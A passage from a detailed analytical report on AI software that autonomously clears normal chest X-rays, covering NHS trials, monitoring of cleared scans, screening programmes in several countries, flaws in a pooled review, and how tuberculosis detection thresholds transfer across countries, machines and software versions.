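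Some NHS hospitals likewise use such software only to order the queue. Queen Victoria Hospital has introduced chest X-ray software from Harrison.ai for this purpose, and its lead radiologist says a clinician will still assess every examination. Phillips's *How AI is revolutionising chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey* reports that Harrison.ai was formerly Annalise.ai.

Clinics in Lithuania have gone further, at least by the vendor's account. Oxipit says its software autonomously reports up to 80% of the routine healthy chest X-rays at Šeškinės Poliklinika, a public clinic that takes over 2,700 chest X-rays a month. At a clinic in Kaunas, healthy people who come for occupational health checks can go home without waiting for a radiologist, according to Oxipit's *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation*.

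The Lithuanian clinic's 80% is hard to reconcile with the 2023 Danish study of ChestLink, in which the software cleared 28% of normal scans. The clinic may have younger and healthier patients, a looser definition of normal, or a higher threshold. If the threshold is higher, the Danish sensitivity of 99.1% no longer applies, and finding the sensitivity in Lithuania would require counting the abnormal scans among those cleared there.

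### When the software and the radiologist agree

The silent trial and the Birmingham audit, like the Finnish study from Oulu, counted a cleared scan as correct if the radiologist's report was also normal. This assumes the report was right, which can only be tested by finding out what happened to the patients.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five NHS trusts. The researchers tested whether moving X-rays flagged by Qure.ai's qXR to the front of the reading queue would speed up lung cancer diagnosis, and found that it did not. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays requested in primary care, and 558 patients turned out to have lung cancer. The researchers sorted these cancers by what the software and the X-ray report had concluded.

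| | Report abnormal | Report normal |
|---|---|---|
| Software found something | 450 | 53 |
| Software found nothing | 22 | 33 |

The software found no abnormality in 55 of the patients with cancer. A study that used the reports as its reference standard would have counted 22 of these as misses and the other 33 as correct. Those 33 patients waited longest, with a median of 177 days from X-ray to diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both the software and the report identified an abnormality.

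Some of the 33 tumours may have been invisible on the X-ray or may have grown afterwards, so follow-up overstates how many misses a careful reader could have prevented. "Found nothing" here also means that none of qXR's detectors responded, and a threshold chosen for clearing scans might have been more cautious. But the trial stopped following patients 156 days after the last X-rays, so it probably missed some of these slow-growing cancers. The radiologists could also see the software's output while reporting, so their agreement with it was not independent, and judging the software against their reports understates the number of preventable misses.

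The software can also be right when it disagrees with the report. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* covers 25,104 X-rays from a general hospital and an oncology centre. The software and the report disagreed on 5,289 of them, and an outside radiologist checked these. In 47, the report had left out a clinically relevant finding.

### Starting in stages

MedImaging's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* (2022) describes how a hospital begins using ChestLink. The software first runs on the hospital's past scans. It then runs under supervision, with Oxipit's medical staff and the hospital's radiologists checking its reports. It reports autonomously only after this supervised stage. Before ChestLink received its CE mark, pilot sites had used it under supervision for more than a year, on more than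 500,000 X-rays.

Running the software on past scans shows how much it would clear locally and provides data for choosing a threshold. A sample of about 1,000, the size that red dot's maker used at each trust, can predict a 20% clearance rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. But only about 200 of those scans would be cleared. At the silent trial's rate of one significant miss in 400, the hospital should expect to find none or one among them, so the sample provides very little evidence about safety.

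Kale pointed out that old scans are useful because the hospital already knows what happened to the patients afterwards. But the machines, the patients and the reporting habits may have changed since the scans were taken, and Birmingham's dated from 2018. Kale wanted a period in shadow mode before any live use, and warned that the mix of diseases in Glasgow, for example, could differ greatly from that in Birmingham.

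Supervised running uses current patients and machines, but a radiologist who sees that the software has called a scan normal may be less inclined to disagree. A silent period avoids this because the radiologist doesn't see the software's output. Both need to last longer than a hospital might expect. At an average site in the silent trial, the software cleared about 2,500 scans a year, or 620 in three months. Even if radiologists found no significant misses among those 620, the true rate could still be almost 0.5%, twice the rate in the trial.

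The results of even a long, trouble-free trial apply only to the software version and machines in use at the time. Woznitza and colleagues kept qXR unchanged throughout their trial, which made the results easier to interpret, but a hospital will receive updates. It would be sensible to repeat at least the silent stage after a major update.

### Noticing a failure when nobody reads the cleared scans

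Hospitals normally find errors in radiology reports by comparing one radiologist's reading with another's. Nash and colleagues point out that this is no longer possible once radiologists stop reading the cleared scans, and suggest that radiologists read a random sample of these scans. They think waiting for reports of harm is not enough, because staff report few of the incidents involving medical devices.

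The random selection must be large enough to distinguish a rise in misses from the usual rate. Suppose that 0.25% of cleared scans contain a significant miss, and that a change at the hospital raises this to 1%. If radiologists re-read 300 randomly selected cleared scans after the change, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one significant miss. But they would also find at least one about half the time if nothing had changed, so a single miss does not show that the rate has risen.

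With 1,000 re-read scans, the hospital should expect 2.5 significant misses at the old rate and 10 at the new one. If it investigates whenever it finds six or more, it will catch the fourfold rise 93% of the time and raise a false alarm about 4% of the time.

An average site in the silent trial that re-read one in ten of its cleared scans would need four years to re-read 1,000. At a constant miss rate of 1%, about 100 patients with a significant abnormality would have wrongly received a normal report in that time, and the re-reading would have found about ten of them. A site that re-read half its cleared scans would reach 1,000 in under ten months, but would lose half of the work saved.

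Hospitals could reach 1,000 re-read scans sooner by pooling them, but pooling can hide a problem at a single hospital. If five hospitals contribute 200 scans each and the miss rate rises to 1% at one of them, the pooled rate is only 0.4% and the alarm goes off about 21% of the time. Pooling is useful for finding a fault in a software update that reaches every hospital, but much less useful for finding that the learned notion of "normal" has stopped working at one site.

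A hospital could also count every error, however minor. About 4% of cleared scans in the live study of red dot had an error, and re-reading about 300 cleared scans would detect a doubling of that rate nearly nine times in ten. But minor errors may not rise together with serious ones. For example, this check would catch a new technician who crops the corners of the lungs out of the images, but it might miss a detector that had stopped responding to small tumours.

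Re-reading cannot catch abnormalities that radiologists are unable to see. In LungIMPACT, experts reviewed disagreements between the software and the reports and saw nothing that needed action in 21,511 cases, but 57 lung cancers later emerged among those cases. Radiologists who know that they are re-reading cleared scans may also expect them to be normal. The hospital can reduce this expectation by mixing the sample, unmarked, into the ordinary reading queue. Nash and colleagues suggest giving radiologists a random share of normal scans for another reason, to maintain their sense of what normal looks like.

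An alarm on the clearance rate needs no radiologist and reacts much faster. An average site in the silent trial handled about 1,050 X-rays a month. If the software normally clears 20% of them, chance alone will rarely move the monthly figure outside a range of about 16% to 24%, so anything beyond that is worth investigating. Each hospital needs its own baseline because the rate varies between sites. In figures that Oxipit published from its customers' sites, the share of studies that the software called normal with high confidence averaged 30% but ranged from 17% to 47%, depending on the type of institution.

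Such an alarm would probably have caught a change like the one in the Scottish breast screening service, where an upgrade roughly tripled the software's recall rate. It works better if the hospital tracks each machine separately. Suppose a hospital has five equally busy machines and one of them starts clearing 40% instead of 20%. The overall rate rises only to 24%, at the edge of the normal range. For the affected machine alone, the normal range is about 12% to 28%, so 40% would stand out within a month.

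A rise in serious misses, however, barely changes the clearance rate, as in the earlier example of overlapping scores. At the average site, a fourfold rise would change it by only 0.15 percentage points. Two large changes can also cancel out, for instance if winter infections lower the clearance rate while a new machine raises it. ChestLink's daily summaries have the same limitation, since they list which scans the software cleared but not which of those were abnormal.

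Some misses will be discovered only when a patient returns with the disease. A hospital can look for these by checking each new cancer diagnosis against its list of cleared scans. This requires no second reading of the scans, and it also finds tumours that a second reader would have overlooked. But it is slow, as the median delay of 177 days in LungIMPACT suggests, and it covers only diseases that someone eventually diagnoses and records. Because each site will see few cases, Nash and colleagues want hospitals to collect adverse events nationally as well as locally, to reveal patterns in the software's errors.

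## Mass screening of mostly healthy people, and the pooled results

Mass screening can clear enough scans to measure a rare error well, which a single hospital can't do in a year. Some countries X-ray everyone who applies for a visa, and others offer a chest X-ray at routine check-ups, so a single programme can run a million scans through the software within two years. Because most of the people are healthy, the software could save radiologists a lot of reading, but its negative predictive value (NPV) will be high even if the software is poor.

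Many of the screening figures in circulation come from *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026), a review that pools 11 studies of screened people and hospital patients. Only two of the studies had published their full counts of correct and incorrect decisions. The reviewers calculated the other counts from the percentages each paper gave, and some of their results contradict the original papers.

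### Visa applicants in the Emirates

The largest dataset comes from AlJasmi, Ghonim and colleagues (2024), *Post-deployment performance of a deep learning algorithm*. They ran Qure.ai's qXR on 1,309,443 chest X-rays from visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates. By the review's count, radiologists called 19,632 (1.5%) abnormal. The software cleared 71.5% of all scans and missed 749 (3.8%) of the abnormal ones.

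About one cleared scan in 1,250 was therefore abnormal. If scans had been cleared at random, one in 67 would have been abnormal, so the software did much better than the low prevalence alone would explain. The resulting NPV of 99.92% matches the figure in Qure.ai's own summary, *Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Ray Classification at Visa Screening Centers in UAE* (2024).

The reference standard was the radiologists' reading, and the summary describes the classification as "more from a TB angle". A radiologist looking for tuberculosis may pass over an enlarged heart. If so, a hospital would call some of the scans counted as correctly cleared abnormal, and some of the 354,308 false alarms would be real findings. At least four of the ten authors worked for Qure.ai, judging by the affiliations in the Frimley study by Kumar and colleagues.

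### A million Indian scans, in two versions

*Autonomous AI for Multi-Pathology Detection in Chest X-Rays* (Subramanian, Jaikumar and colleagues, 2025) describes software trained on about four million Indian X-rays and then run on another million. According to the review's table, the software cleared 99.8% of the second set and missed 1,011 of 3,033 abnormal scans, or one in three.

The paper itself reports something very different: a sensitivity of 99.6%, an NPV of 99.9%, and a precision of 99.8%, meaning that 99.8% of flagged scans were truly abnormal. It doesn't state how many scans were abnormal, but these percentages nearly determine the answer. Let π be the abnormal share. The software misses 0.4% of the abnormal scans, or 0.004π. These make up 0.1% of the cleared scans, so the cleared scans amount to about 4π. The flagged scans amount to about π, because nearly all of them are abnormal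 and nearly all abnormal scans are among them. Together that makes 5π, which has to equal all the scans, so π is about 20%. (Because the published figures are rounded, it could be anything from 10% to 30%.)

| | Review's reconstruction | Implied by the paper's percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scans | 3,033 (0.3%) | about 200,000 (20%) |
| Clearance rate | 99.8% | about 80% |
| Abnormal scans missed | 1,011 (33%) | about 800 (0.4%) |
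| Abnormal share of cleared scans | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The reconstruction matches the paper's precision and NPV but not its sensitivity. The software misses a third of all abnormal scans in one set of results and almost none in the other.

The paper's version isn't reliable either. It lists a post-deployment sensitivity of 100.35% for tuberculosis, which is impossible. For patients over 75, it gives a sensitivity of 96.3%, a specificity of 96.9% and an AUC of 0.885. If 96.3% of abnormal scans score above the threshold and 96.9% of normal ones score below it, at least 93% of abnormal–normal pairs are ranked correctly, so the AUC must be at least 0.93. The radiologists who validated the deployed software could also see its output before they accepted or rejected it.

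The Indian scans, which the review classes as "general population", came from hospitals and diagnostic centres, so they aren't evidence about screening anyway. It seems best to leave this study out of any estimate of how well such software works.

### Three Korean check-up centres

Much smaller studies from South Korea are more informative because the researchers checked the X-rays against CT scans. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Identification of Normal Chest Radiographs*, tested the same Lunit detector that the Dutch researchers had used to identify normal X-rays, and also used the highest of its ten scores. All 5,887 adults had a chest X-ray and a CT scan within a month of each other at one of three health screening centres. The first author worked for Lunit.

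The researchers chose two thresholds in advance, using 1,280 images from the product's internal validation set, 384 of them abnormal. Neither threshold missed a visible abnormality in that set. On the screened adults, the threshold of 5 cleared 18% of all scans and missed 5 of 405 visible abnormalities. The threshold of 10 cleared 40% and missed 14, or 3.5%. At that rate, we would expect about 13 misses among the 384 abnormal validation images, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. People who come for a check-up probably have subtler disease than those whose images developers collect.

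At both thresholds, the software flagged all 18 visible lung cancers and all 15 visible cases of tuberculosis. Another six people had lung cancer, but none of the three radiologists identified their X-rays as abnormal, and the study counts these scans as normal.

Yoo and colleagues give only pooled results. An earlier paper on the same people, *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021), reports results for each centre. It tested an older version of the Lunit software at a threshold of 15, which is meant for detecting disease and is less cautious than a threshold for clearing scans. The last two columns below are calculated from the published percentages.

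| Centre | Visibly abnormal | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Clearance rate | Abnormal share of cleared scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | 3.7% | 0.88 | 89% | 74% | 72% | 0.6% |
| Incheon | 9.8% | 0.74 | 79% | 55% | 52% | 3.9% |
| Daejeon | 6.9% | 0.91 | 84% | 85% | 81% | 1.3% |

All three centres examined people at health check-ups in the same country and the same year, yet specificity ranged from 55% to 85%. The low AUC in Incheon shows that changing the threshold would not have been enough to fix performance there.

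Kim and colleagues point out that Incheon had more abnormalities that this version of the software was not built to detect, such as widened airways (bronchiectasis). This could explain the lower sensitivity, but not why the software also raised false alarms on 45% of the normal scans in Incheon and only 15% in Daejeon. Differences in machines or image processing might explain this difference, but the paper does not examine them.

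Sensitivity again depended on the reference standard. Across all three centres, it was 83% for abnormalities that at least one radiologist could see on the X-ray, but 70% for all abnormalities that the CT showed.

### Moscow, where the software raised no false alarms

Moscow's health department ran the largest prospective study, from May to September 2024. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* (Vasilev, 2025) reports that three Russian products processed 575,549 chest images from check-ups and cleared 54.8% of them. The review reports a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 100% for the programme, with no false alarms.

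It would be very surprising if the software matched the radiologists' verdict on every normal scan. The researchers treated specificity as unimportant and set all three products to maximum sensitivity, a setting that normally flags many healthy people. Experienced radiologists also disagree with each other on about one scan in six.

The zero is most likely an assumption that the table presents as a measured result. The products cleared 315,491 scans and flagged the other 260,058, and the review counts all 260,058 as correctly flagged abnormal scans. The expert checks described in the follow-up papers looked for errors among the cleared scans, so probably nobody measured how many of the flagged scans were normal.

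A prevalence of 45% is hard to believe, even with a broad definition of "not normal" that included age-related changes, congenital features and the after-effects of surgery. The review's introduction gives the abnormal share of chest X-rays as 1% to 20%. Nikitin, Plaksin and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of the methods of operation of the artificial intelligence system*, state that up to 95% of such screening images show no pathology.

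The experts found 411 misses among the cleared scans. Under more ordinary assumptions, the sensitivity would be 98.6% and the specificity 58% if 5% of all the scans were truly abnormal, or 99.6% and 68% if 20% were. Both specificities lie between those from Korea and the Emirates.

The misses are better evidence. Bazhin, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy (2025), in *Errors in automated triage of preventive chest scans*, classified 290 of them as clinically significant and the other 121, mostly healed fractures and calcifications, as not significant. The Moscow study's rate of 0.05% is the 290 divided by all scans, the same method Storey and colleagues used in the NHS silent trial. Significant misses were 0.09% of cleared scans, or about one in 1,100. The NHS rate was 0.25%. Since serious disease should be much rarer at check-ups than in hospitals, the lower rate doesn't show that the Moscow products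 were better.

Some of the people in the Moscow programme weren't healthy. Of the 290 significant misses, 188 involved areas of infiltration or consolidation, which often indicate pneumonia, and 161 of those 188 patients had signs of an acute respiratory illness. Bazhin and colleagues argue that such patients should have had a diagnostic X-ray rather than being screened. A programme that clears scans therefore depends on doctors sending the right people, and referral practices can differ between cities even if the images and software are the same.

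The Moscow group has proposed that two products check every scan and a radiologist read any scan that either product flags. According to the review, this should "completely mitigate clinically significant errors". The group tested the idea in *The feasibility of double automated reading of chest radiographic screening results* (Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) by giving each of the 411 missed scans to a second product. But this caught only 130 of them, including 74 of the 290 significant ones. One product caught 36% of the scans that the other two had missed, while another caught none of the 53 it was given.

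If the products made errors independently, a second one with a sensitivity near 99% would have caught nearly all of these. Evidently they tend to miss the same faint opacities. The test used only missed scans, so it doesn't measure how many more normal scans would go to a radiologist if two products had to agree.

### Pooling the 11 studies

The review's pooled sensitivity is 97.8% (95% interval 94.8% to 99.1%) and its pooled specificity is 94.8% (53.0% to 99.7%). The specificity interval is so wide that the software could be clearing anywhere from about half of normal scans to nearly all of them.

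Even the central figure is misleading, because the review calls it a median, but the median of the 12 specificities in its table is 71% (one study contributed two datasets). Pooling methods of this kind usually average the log-odds, and a specificity close to 100% has a very large influence on that average. A simple average of the log-odds in the table gives 94%, close to the published figure, but excluding Moscow and India reduces it to 69%. The high pooled specificity therefore comes mostly from one programme that apparently didn't check its flagged scans and one paper whose figures contradict each other.

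The review also lists the wrong clearance rate for three studies. For the 2023 Danish study by Plesner and colleagues, it lists 28.0%, but the software cleared 130 of 1,529 scans, or 8.5%. The 28% is the share of scans that were normal and, by coincidence, also the share of normal scans that the software cleared. For the East Kent study by Blake and colleagues, the review again gives the share of scans that were normal, 39.3%, but the software cleared 27%. For the Dutch study by Schalekamp and colleagues, it lists 53%, which is the share of normal scans that the software cleared at the cautious threshold. The software cleared 19% of all scans at that threshold, and Schalekamp and colleagues put the possible saving in work at 15%.

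All of these errors exaggerate the work saved. The review also reports a "weighted average" clearance rate of 42.3%, but this is the plain average of the 12 rows. Weighting the rows by their number of scans would give 77%, mainly because of the Emirates and India. Neither number is a sensible forecast for any particular hospital.

Vasilev and colleagues also tried to explain why the results varied so much. They fitted a regression with one factor, whether a study examined the general population or hospital patients, and found that it accounted for 100% of the variation. They estimated a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 100% for the general population, and 96.2% and 70% for hospital patients. If this were right, it would nearly settle the question of transfer, since a buyer would only need to know which kind of population the software will be used on.

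It cannot be right if the regression used the figures in the table. The three studies that the review labels "general population" have sensitivities of 99.9%, 97.2% and 66.7%, and specificities of 100%, 47.9% and 100%. The 66.7%, which contradicts the original Indian paper, rests on 3,033 abnormal scans, so chance could move it by only about two percentage points. A model that predicts 99.9% sensitivity for all three studies therefore leaves much of the variation between them unexplained.

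The table's entry for Yoo and colleagues contains another, less harmful mistake. The Korean researchers counted 405 visible abnormalities, of which 227 were clearly visible. The reviewers added the two numbers, counting the 227 twice. The correct sensitivity is 96.5%, not 97.2%.

Even with correct figures, the regression could not separate the effect of population from everything else that varied, because it includes only 11 studies. The Moscow products ran at maximum sensitivity, and the Emirati radiologists were reading with tuberculosis in mind. The hospital studies also used very different definitions of normal. If such choices differ between the two groups of studies, their effect will look like an effect of population. The three Korean centres also show that specificity can vary by 30 percentage points within a population type that the regression treats as uniform.

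The reviewers were not well placed to notice these problems, because four of the eight also worked on the Moscow study, which supplies 85% of the abnormal scans in the review. They rated that study as having a low risk of bias. They graded the overall certainty of the evidence as low, but their abstract concludes that autonomous systems are "ready to be implemented in clinical practice".

### From check-ups to hospital patients

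A hospital may still want to know whether good screening results are a reason to trust a product. qXR allows a rough test, since researchers have evaluated it both in the Emirates and at two English trusts. If its sensitivity (96.2%) and specificity (72.5%) at the visa centres held in England, the formulas for clearance rate and NPV would predict its results at each trust from the local prevalence alone.

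| | Abnormal scans | Clearance rate: predicted | Clearance rate: found | Abnormal share of cleared scans: predicted | Abnormal share of cleared scans: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frimley | 12% | 64% | 67% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| East Kent | 61% | 31% | 27% | 7.5% | 0.8% |

The predicted clearance rates are close to the observed rates at both trusts. The predicted error rate is also close in Frimley, where patients came from general practitioners and outpatient clinics and so most resembled a screened population. This match may be luck, since there were only two misses in Frimley. In East Kent, the predicted error rate is about ten times too high because the software's sensitivity there was 99.7%.

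The spectrum effect could explain the East Kent result, since hospital patients tend to have more obvious disease than people at a check-up. But the studies may also have used different versions and thresholds of qXR, and East Kent counted every disputed scan as abnormal. The error happened to be in the safe direction, but it could go the other way at a hospital with many subtle cancers.

If a product's version and threshold stay the same, screening data can give a hospital a first estimate of how much reading the software might save. The estimate will probably be too high if the patients are old, as the nine-site English study suggests. It would also be unwise to apply it to bedside X-rays of patients who cannot stand, because people at a check-up or a visa centre rarely need them. Screening data are a much weaker guide to how many sick patients the software would clear, because that depends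 on the hospital's case mix and on what its radiologists count as abnormal.

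## Tuberculosis software compared across countries

The hospital and screening studies mostly used radiologists' opinions as the reference standard, so when results differed between sites, it was hard to tell whether the software had done worse or the radiologists read X-rays differently. Tuberculosis allows a clearer comparison because the same few products run in many countries, and a laboratory test on sputum (mucus coughed up from the lungs) determines who is ill without anyone looking at the X-ray.

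Computer-aided detection (CAD) software clears people who score below the threshold without a sputum test. The World Health Organization (WHO) endorsed such software in 2021. For this kind of test, WHO sets minimum targets of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

### What "not suggestive of tuberculosis" means

An X-ray can be very abnormal without suggesting tuberculosis. If CAD software clears someone with an enlarged heart or a tumour, a tuberculosis study counts this as correct as long as the sputum test is negative. That is acceptable when the only decision is who needs a sputum test, but it would be dangerous if the programme told people that their X-rays were normal.

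People with tuberculosis can also have normal X-rays. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 products on 774 people from a national survey in South Africa. The survey's physicians had labelled each X-ray as normal, suggestive of tuberculosis, or abnormal in some other way. They labelled the X-rays of 18 of the 258 people with tuberculosis as normal, and those of 317 of the 516 people without it as suggestive of tuberculosis. Software that uses only the X-ray is therefore unlikely to match the sputum test perfectly.

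Sputum tests are sometimes wrong too. Qin and colleagues counted people as ill if they tested positive on either Xpert, a rapid genetic test for the bacterium, or a laboratory culture. Of the 258 people counted as ill, 57 had a negative culture and 38 had a negative Xpert result. Codlin, Dao and colleagues note in *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (2021) that Xpert can also stay positive for months after successful treatment. But these errors don't depend on how local radiologists read X-rays.

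A bigger problem is that the South African survey took sputum only from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, so anyone with tuberculosis but neither of these is missing from the data. Qin and colleagues say the sensitivities they reported are probably too high for this reason.

### One threshold in seven countries

The broadest comparison avoids this problem by taking sputum from every participant, whatever their X-ray showed. In *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison*, Worodria, Castro and colleagues (2026) ran seven products on X-rays from 3,901 adults in seven countries. All the participants had gone to outpatient clinics after coughing for at least two weeks.

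At 90% sensitivity, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5% across the products. CAD4TB, from the Dutch company Delft Imaging, had the highest specificity, and qXR and Lunit's INSIGHT CXR also reached the 70% specificity target. With the weakest product, about 69% of the people without tuberculosis would have needed a sputum test.

The results for individual countries come from the study's preprint, *An independent, multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison of automated chest x-ray algorithms* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2024), which covered five of the products and 3,927 people. The vendors supplied the software free but had no access to the images and no part in the analysis. The patients differed greatly between countries. The last column below is calculated from the published counts, and "bacterial load" there means the amount of bacterial DNA that Xpert found.

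| Country | People | Had tuberculosis | Had HIV | Had tuberculosis in the past | Medium or high bacterial load, among Xpert-positive people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 772 | 11% | 0.5% | 26% | 40% |
| Vietnam | 664 | 30% | 0.6% | 24% | 44% |
| South Africa | 477 | 19% | 38% | 32% | 52% |
| Uganda | 927 | 33% | 25% | 14% | 67% |
| India | 547 | 9% | 3% | 15% | 33% |
| Tanzania | 224 | 16% | 32% | 28% | 25% |
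| Madagascar | 316 | 41% | 1% | 15% | 75% |

For CAD4TB, a threshold of 36.31 gave 90% sensitivity across all patients combined. In individual countries, sensitivity at that threshold ranged from 80% to 95.5%, and specificity from 67% to 83.6%. Only South Africa met both WHO targets. Specificity in Vietnam and Madagascar was clearly below the overall figure.

Sensitivity appears to be lowest in Tanzania, at 80%, which would mean the software detected 28 of 35 patients. With so few patients, chance may explain part of the shortfall. But Tanzania also had the smallest share of patients with medium or high bacterial loads, which Worodria and colleagues suggest is the reason. This would be an example of the spectrum effect, since people with fewer bacteria tend to have less visible disease.

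Lowering the threshold in Tanzania until CAD4TB reached 90% sensitivity cut its specificity to 47.6%. The lower threshold detected about four more patients but also flagged at least 37 more of the 189 people without tuberculosis. This suggests that the scores of people with and without tuberculosis overlapped, rather than that all scores had shifted by a similar amount.

The products performed better elsewhere with new thresholds. In each country, at least one of the five met the WHO targets or came close once its threshold was set for that country. Achieving this would be somewhat harder in practice than the results suggest, because the researchers chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same patients. In Tanzania, for example, the new threshold depended on the scores of about four people. A programme would also have to know in advance which product would do best locally.

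Separate thresholds can also correct most of the difference between men and women. At a single threshold, women had lower sensitivity and men had lower specificity, as we would expect if women's scores were lower whether or not they had tuberculosis. But new thresholds did not bring any product close to the targets for people with HIV or people who had previously had tuberculosis. The 2026 paper adds people aged 50 and over to these groups.

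Even if the software were equally accurate everywhere, a cleared person's risk of having tuberculosis would still vary by site. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 73.8%, about one in 75 cleared people would have tuberculosis at the Indian clinics, compared with one in 11 at the clinics in Madagascar.

An earlier analysis found less benefit from local thresholds. *Chest X-ray Analysis With Deep Learning-Based Software as a Triage Test* (2022) pooled the individual records of 3,727 people from four studies and re-scored their X-rays with three products. Sensitivity and specificity varied between studies even at the same threshold. At a pooled sensitivity of 90%, specificity was only 54% to 60%. Worodria and colleagues reported that country-specific thresholds did not substantially improve these results.

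The 2022 analysis nevertheless concludes that users need thresholds from their own patients. A local threshold can restore sensitivity even where overlap keeps specificity low. The products in the analysis were older, including CAD4TB version 6 and qXR version 2, so some of the improvement since then may come from better software.

### The same software in other populations

Several independent studies have tested version 7 of CAD4TB, so thresholds can be compared for identical software. One of them, *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), used 6,524 X-rays from a national survey in Lesotho and from clinics in Lesotho and South Africa.

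| Study | People | AUC | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Survey participants with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, South Africa | 0.84–0.86 | 3 | 90% | 56% |
| Nzimande and colleagues | Survey participants and clinic patients, Lesotho and South Africa | 0.87 | 21 | 90% | 65% |
| Worodria and colleagues, 2024 | Clinic patients with a cough, seven countries | 0.82 | 36 | 90% | 74% |
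| Codlin and colleagues | People screened by mobile X-ray, Vietnam | 0.82 | 47 | 95.5% | 45% |

The AUCs are close together, so CAD4TB ranked people about equally well in all four groups. The thresholds range from 3 to 47, and the Vietnamese one would be even higher for a sensitivity of 90%. Qin and colleagues cite another evaluation of the same version in which 90% sensitivity required a threshold of 50. In their South African sample, that threshold would have given a sensitivity of 64%, missing about 93 of the 258 people with tuberculosis instead of the 26 missed at 90% sensitivity.

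Other products had the same problem. Using the same software versions as before, Qin and colleagues applied thresholds that had given a sensitivity above 95% in Vietnam to data from South Africa, where sensitivity was 83% for qXR, 76% for InferRead and 66% for CAD4TB.

The South African threshold of 3 probably has to be so low because of the kind of patient a survey finds. Of those with tuberculosis, 57% had no symptoms. At 90% sensitivity, the software can miss 26 patients, and the 18 whose X-rays looked normal to a physician could account for most of these. The threshold therefore depends on a small group with barely visible disease. In Vietnam, 72% of participants were 55 or older and a third had had tuberculosis before, so even people without active disease may have scored high. The X-ray machines also differed, and none of these studies separates the causes.

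The table also shows a weakness of the AUC. CAD4TB had a higher AUC in the South African survey than in the seven-country study, but its specificity at 90% sensitivity was 18 percentage points lower. A threshold for clearing people depends mostly on the lowest-scoring patients, while the AUC reflects all of them. A programme should therefore ask for the specificity at the sensitivity it needs, not just the AUC.

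The ranking of products also differed between studies. CAD4TB was the most specific of the five products in the seven-country preprint, but six of the 12 products tested in South Africa were more specific than CAD4TB at a sensitivity of about 90%. Some of these were different versions or were not in the preprint, so this is only weak evidence that the best product depends on the country. It is still a reason not to choose a product based on a test done elsewhere.

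A programme also cannot use one product's threshold for another. Some manufacturers recommend a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that threshold, JF CXR-2 had a sensitivity of 86% in South Africa, while ChestEye missed more than half of the people with tuberculosis. But ChestEye ranked people by their likelihood of having tuberculosis almost as well as JF CXR-2 did, and at a threshold of 0.08 it had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 61%.

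### A software update and five X-ray machines

Nzimande and colleagues compared versions 6 and 7 of CAD4TB on the same X-rays. Version 7 was better, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.83. At 90% sensitivity, its specificity was 65%, about ten percentage points higher than version 6's. But the threshold that gave this sensitivity was 52 for version 6 and 21 for version 7.

Installing the update and keeping the threshold at 52 would therefore have made a programme's screening worse, even though the new software was better. Under version 7, a quarter of the people with tuberculosis scored below about 42, so the old threshold would miss more than a quarter of them. (The paper gives this group's median as 27, which is below the lower quartile and must be a misprint.) The old threshold flagged about half of all participants under version 6 but would flag fewer than a quarter under version 7, so the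 programme would have done far fewer sputum tests and might have welcomed the change.

The study also reports thresholds for five kinds of X-ray machine. The locations in the table are inferred from the participant counts, and all the table's results are for version 7.

| Machine | Where it was used | People with tuberculosis | AUC | Threshold for 90% sensitivity | Threshold for 70% specificity |
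|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | Clinics, South Africa | 65 | 0.91 | 29 | 21 |
| Delft Light | Clinics, Lesotho | 69 | 0.84 | 28 | 35 |
| Innomed, first model | Survey, Lesotho | 48 | 0.83 | 7 | 21 |
| Innomed, second model | Survey, Lesotho | 89 | 0.87 | 26 | 27 |
| Sedecal | Survey, Lesotho | 17 | 0.83 | 39 | 33 |

The thresholds for 90% sensitivity range from 7 to 39, but they depend on very few patients. For the Sedecal machine, the scores of one or two people determine the threshold. The thresholds for 70% specificity are more reliable because each machine X-rayed at least 477 people without tuberculosis. They still range from 21 to 35, and from 21 to 33 within the Lesotho survey alone.

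This suggests that a threshold can fail to transfer between machines in the same country, but the machines may have served different districts, which could also explain the result. The comparison between countries is weaker still. CAD4TB had a higher AUC in South Africa than in Lesotho, but all the South African X-rays came from the Fujifilm machine and none of the Lesotho ones did, so we can't tell from these data whether the country or the machine caused the difference.

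Codlin and colleagues found a similar pattern in Vietnam. ChestEye had an AUC of 0.77 on one X-ray system and 0.65 on another. But tuberculosis was about three times as common among the people X-rayed on the second system, so the two groups probably differed in other ways too.

### Old scars and HIV

The two thresholds in the last table can also show whether resetting the threshold is enough. Sensitivity is at least 90% at or below the first, and specificity is at least 70% at or above the second. If the first is lower than the second, no threshold meets both targets. The bigger the gap, the further the group is from meeting them. Here are the same figures for groups of people, again for version 7.

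| Group | AUC | Threshold for 90% sensitivity | Threshold for 70% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.86 | 7 | 18 |
| Men | 0.86 | 29 | 34 |
| Aged 15 to 34 | 0.92 | 19 | 12 |
| Aged 35 to 59 | 0.88 | 22 | 26 |
| Aged 60 and over | 0.79 | 19 | 38 |
| No past tuberculosis | 0.89 | 16 | 21 |
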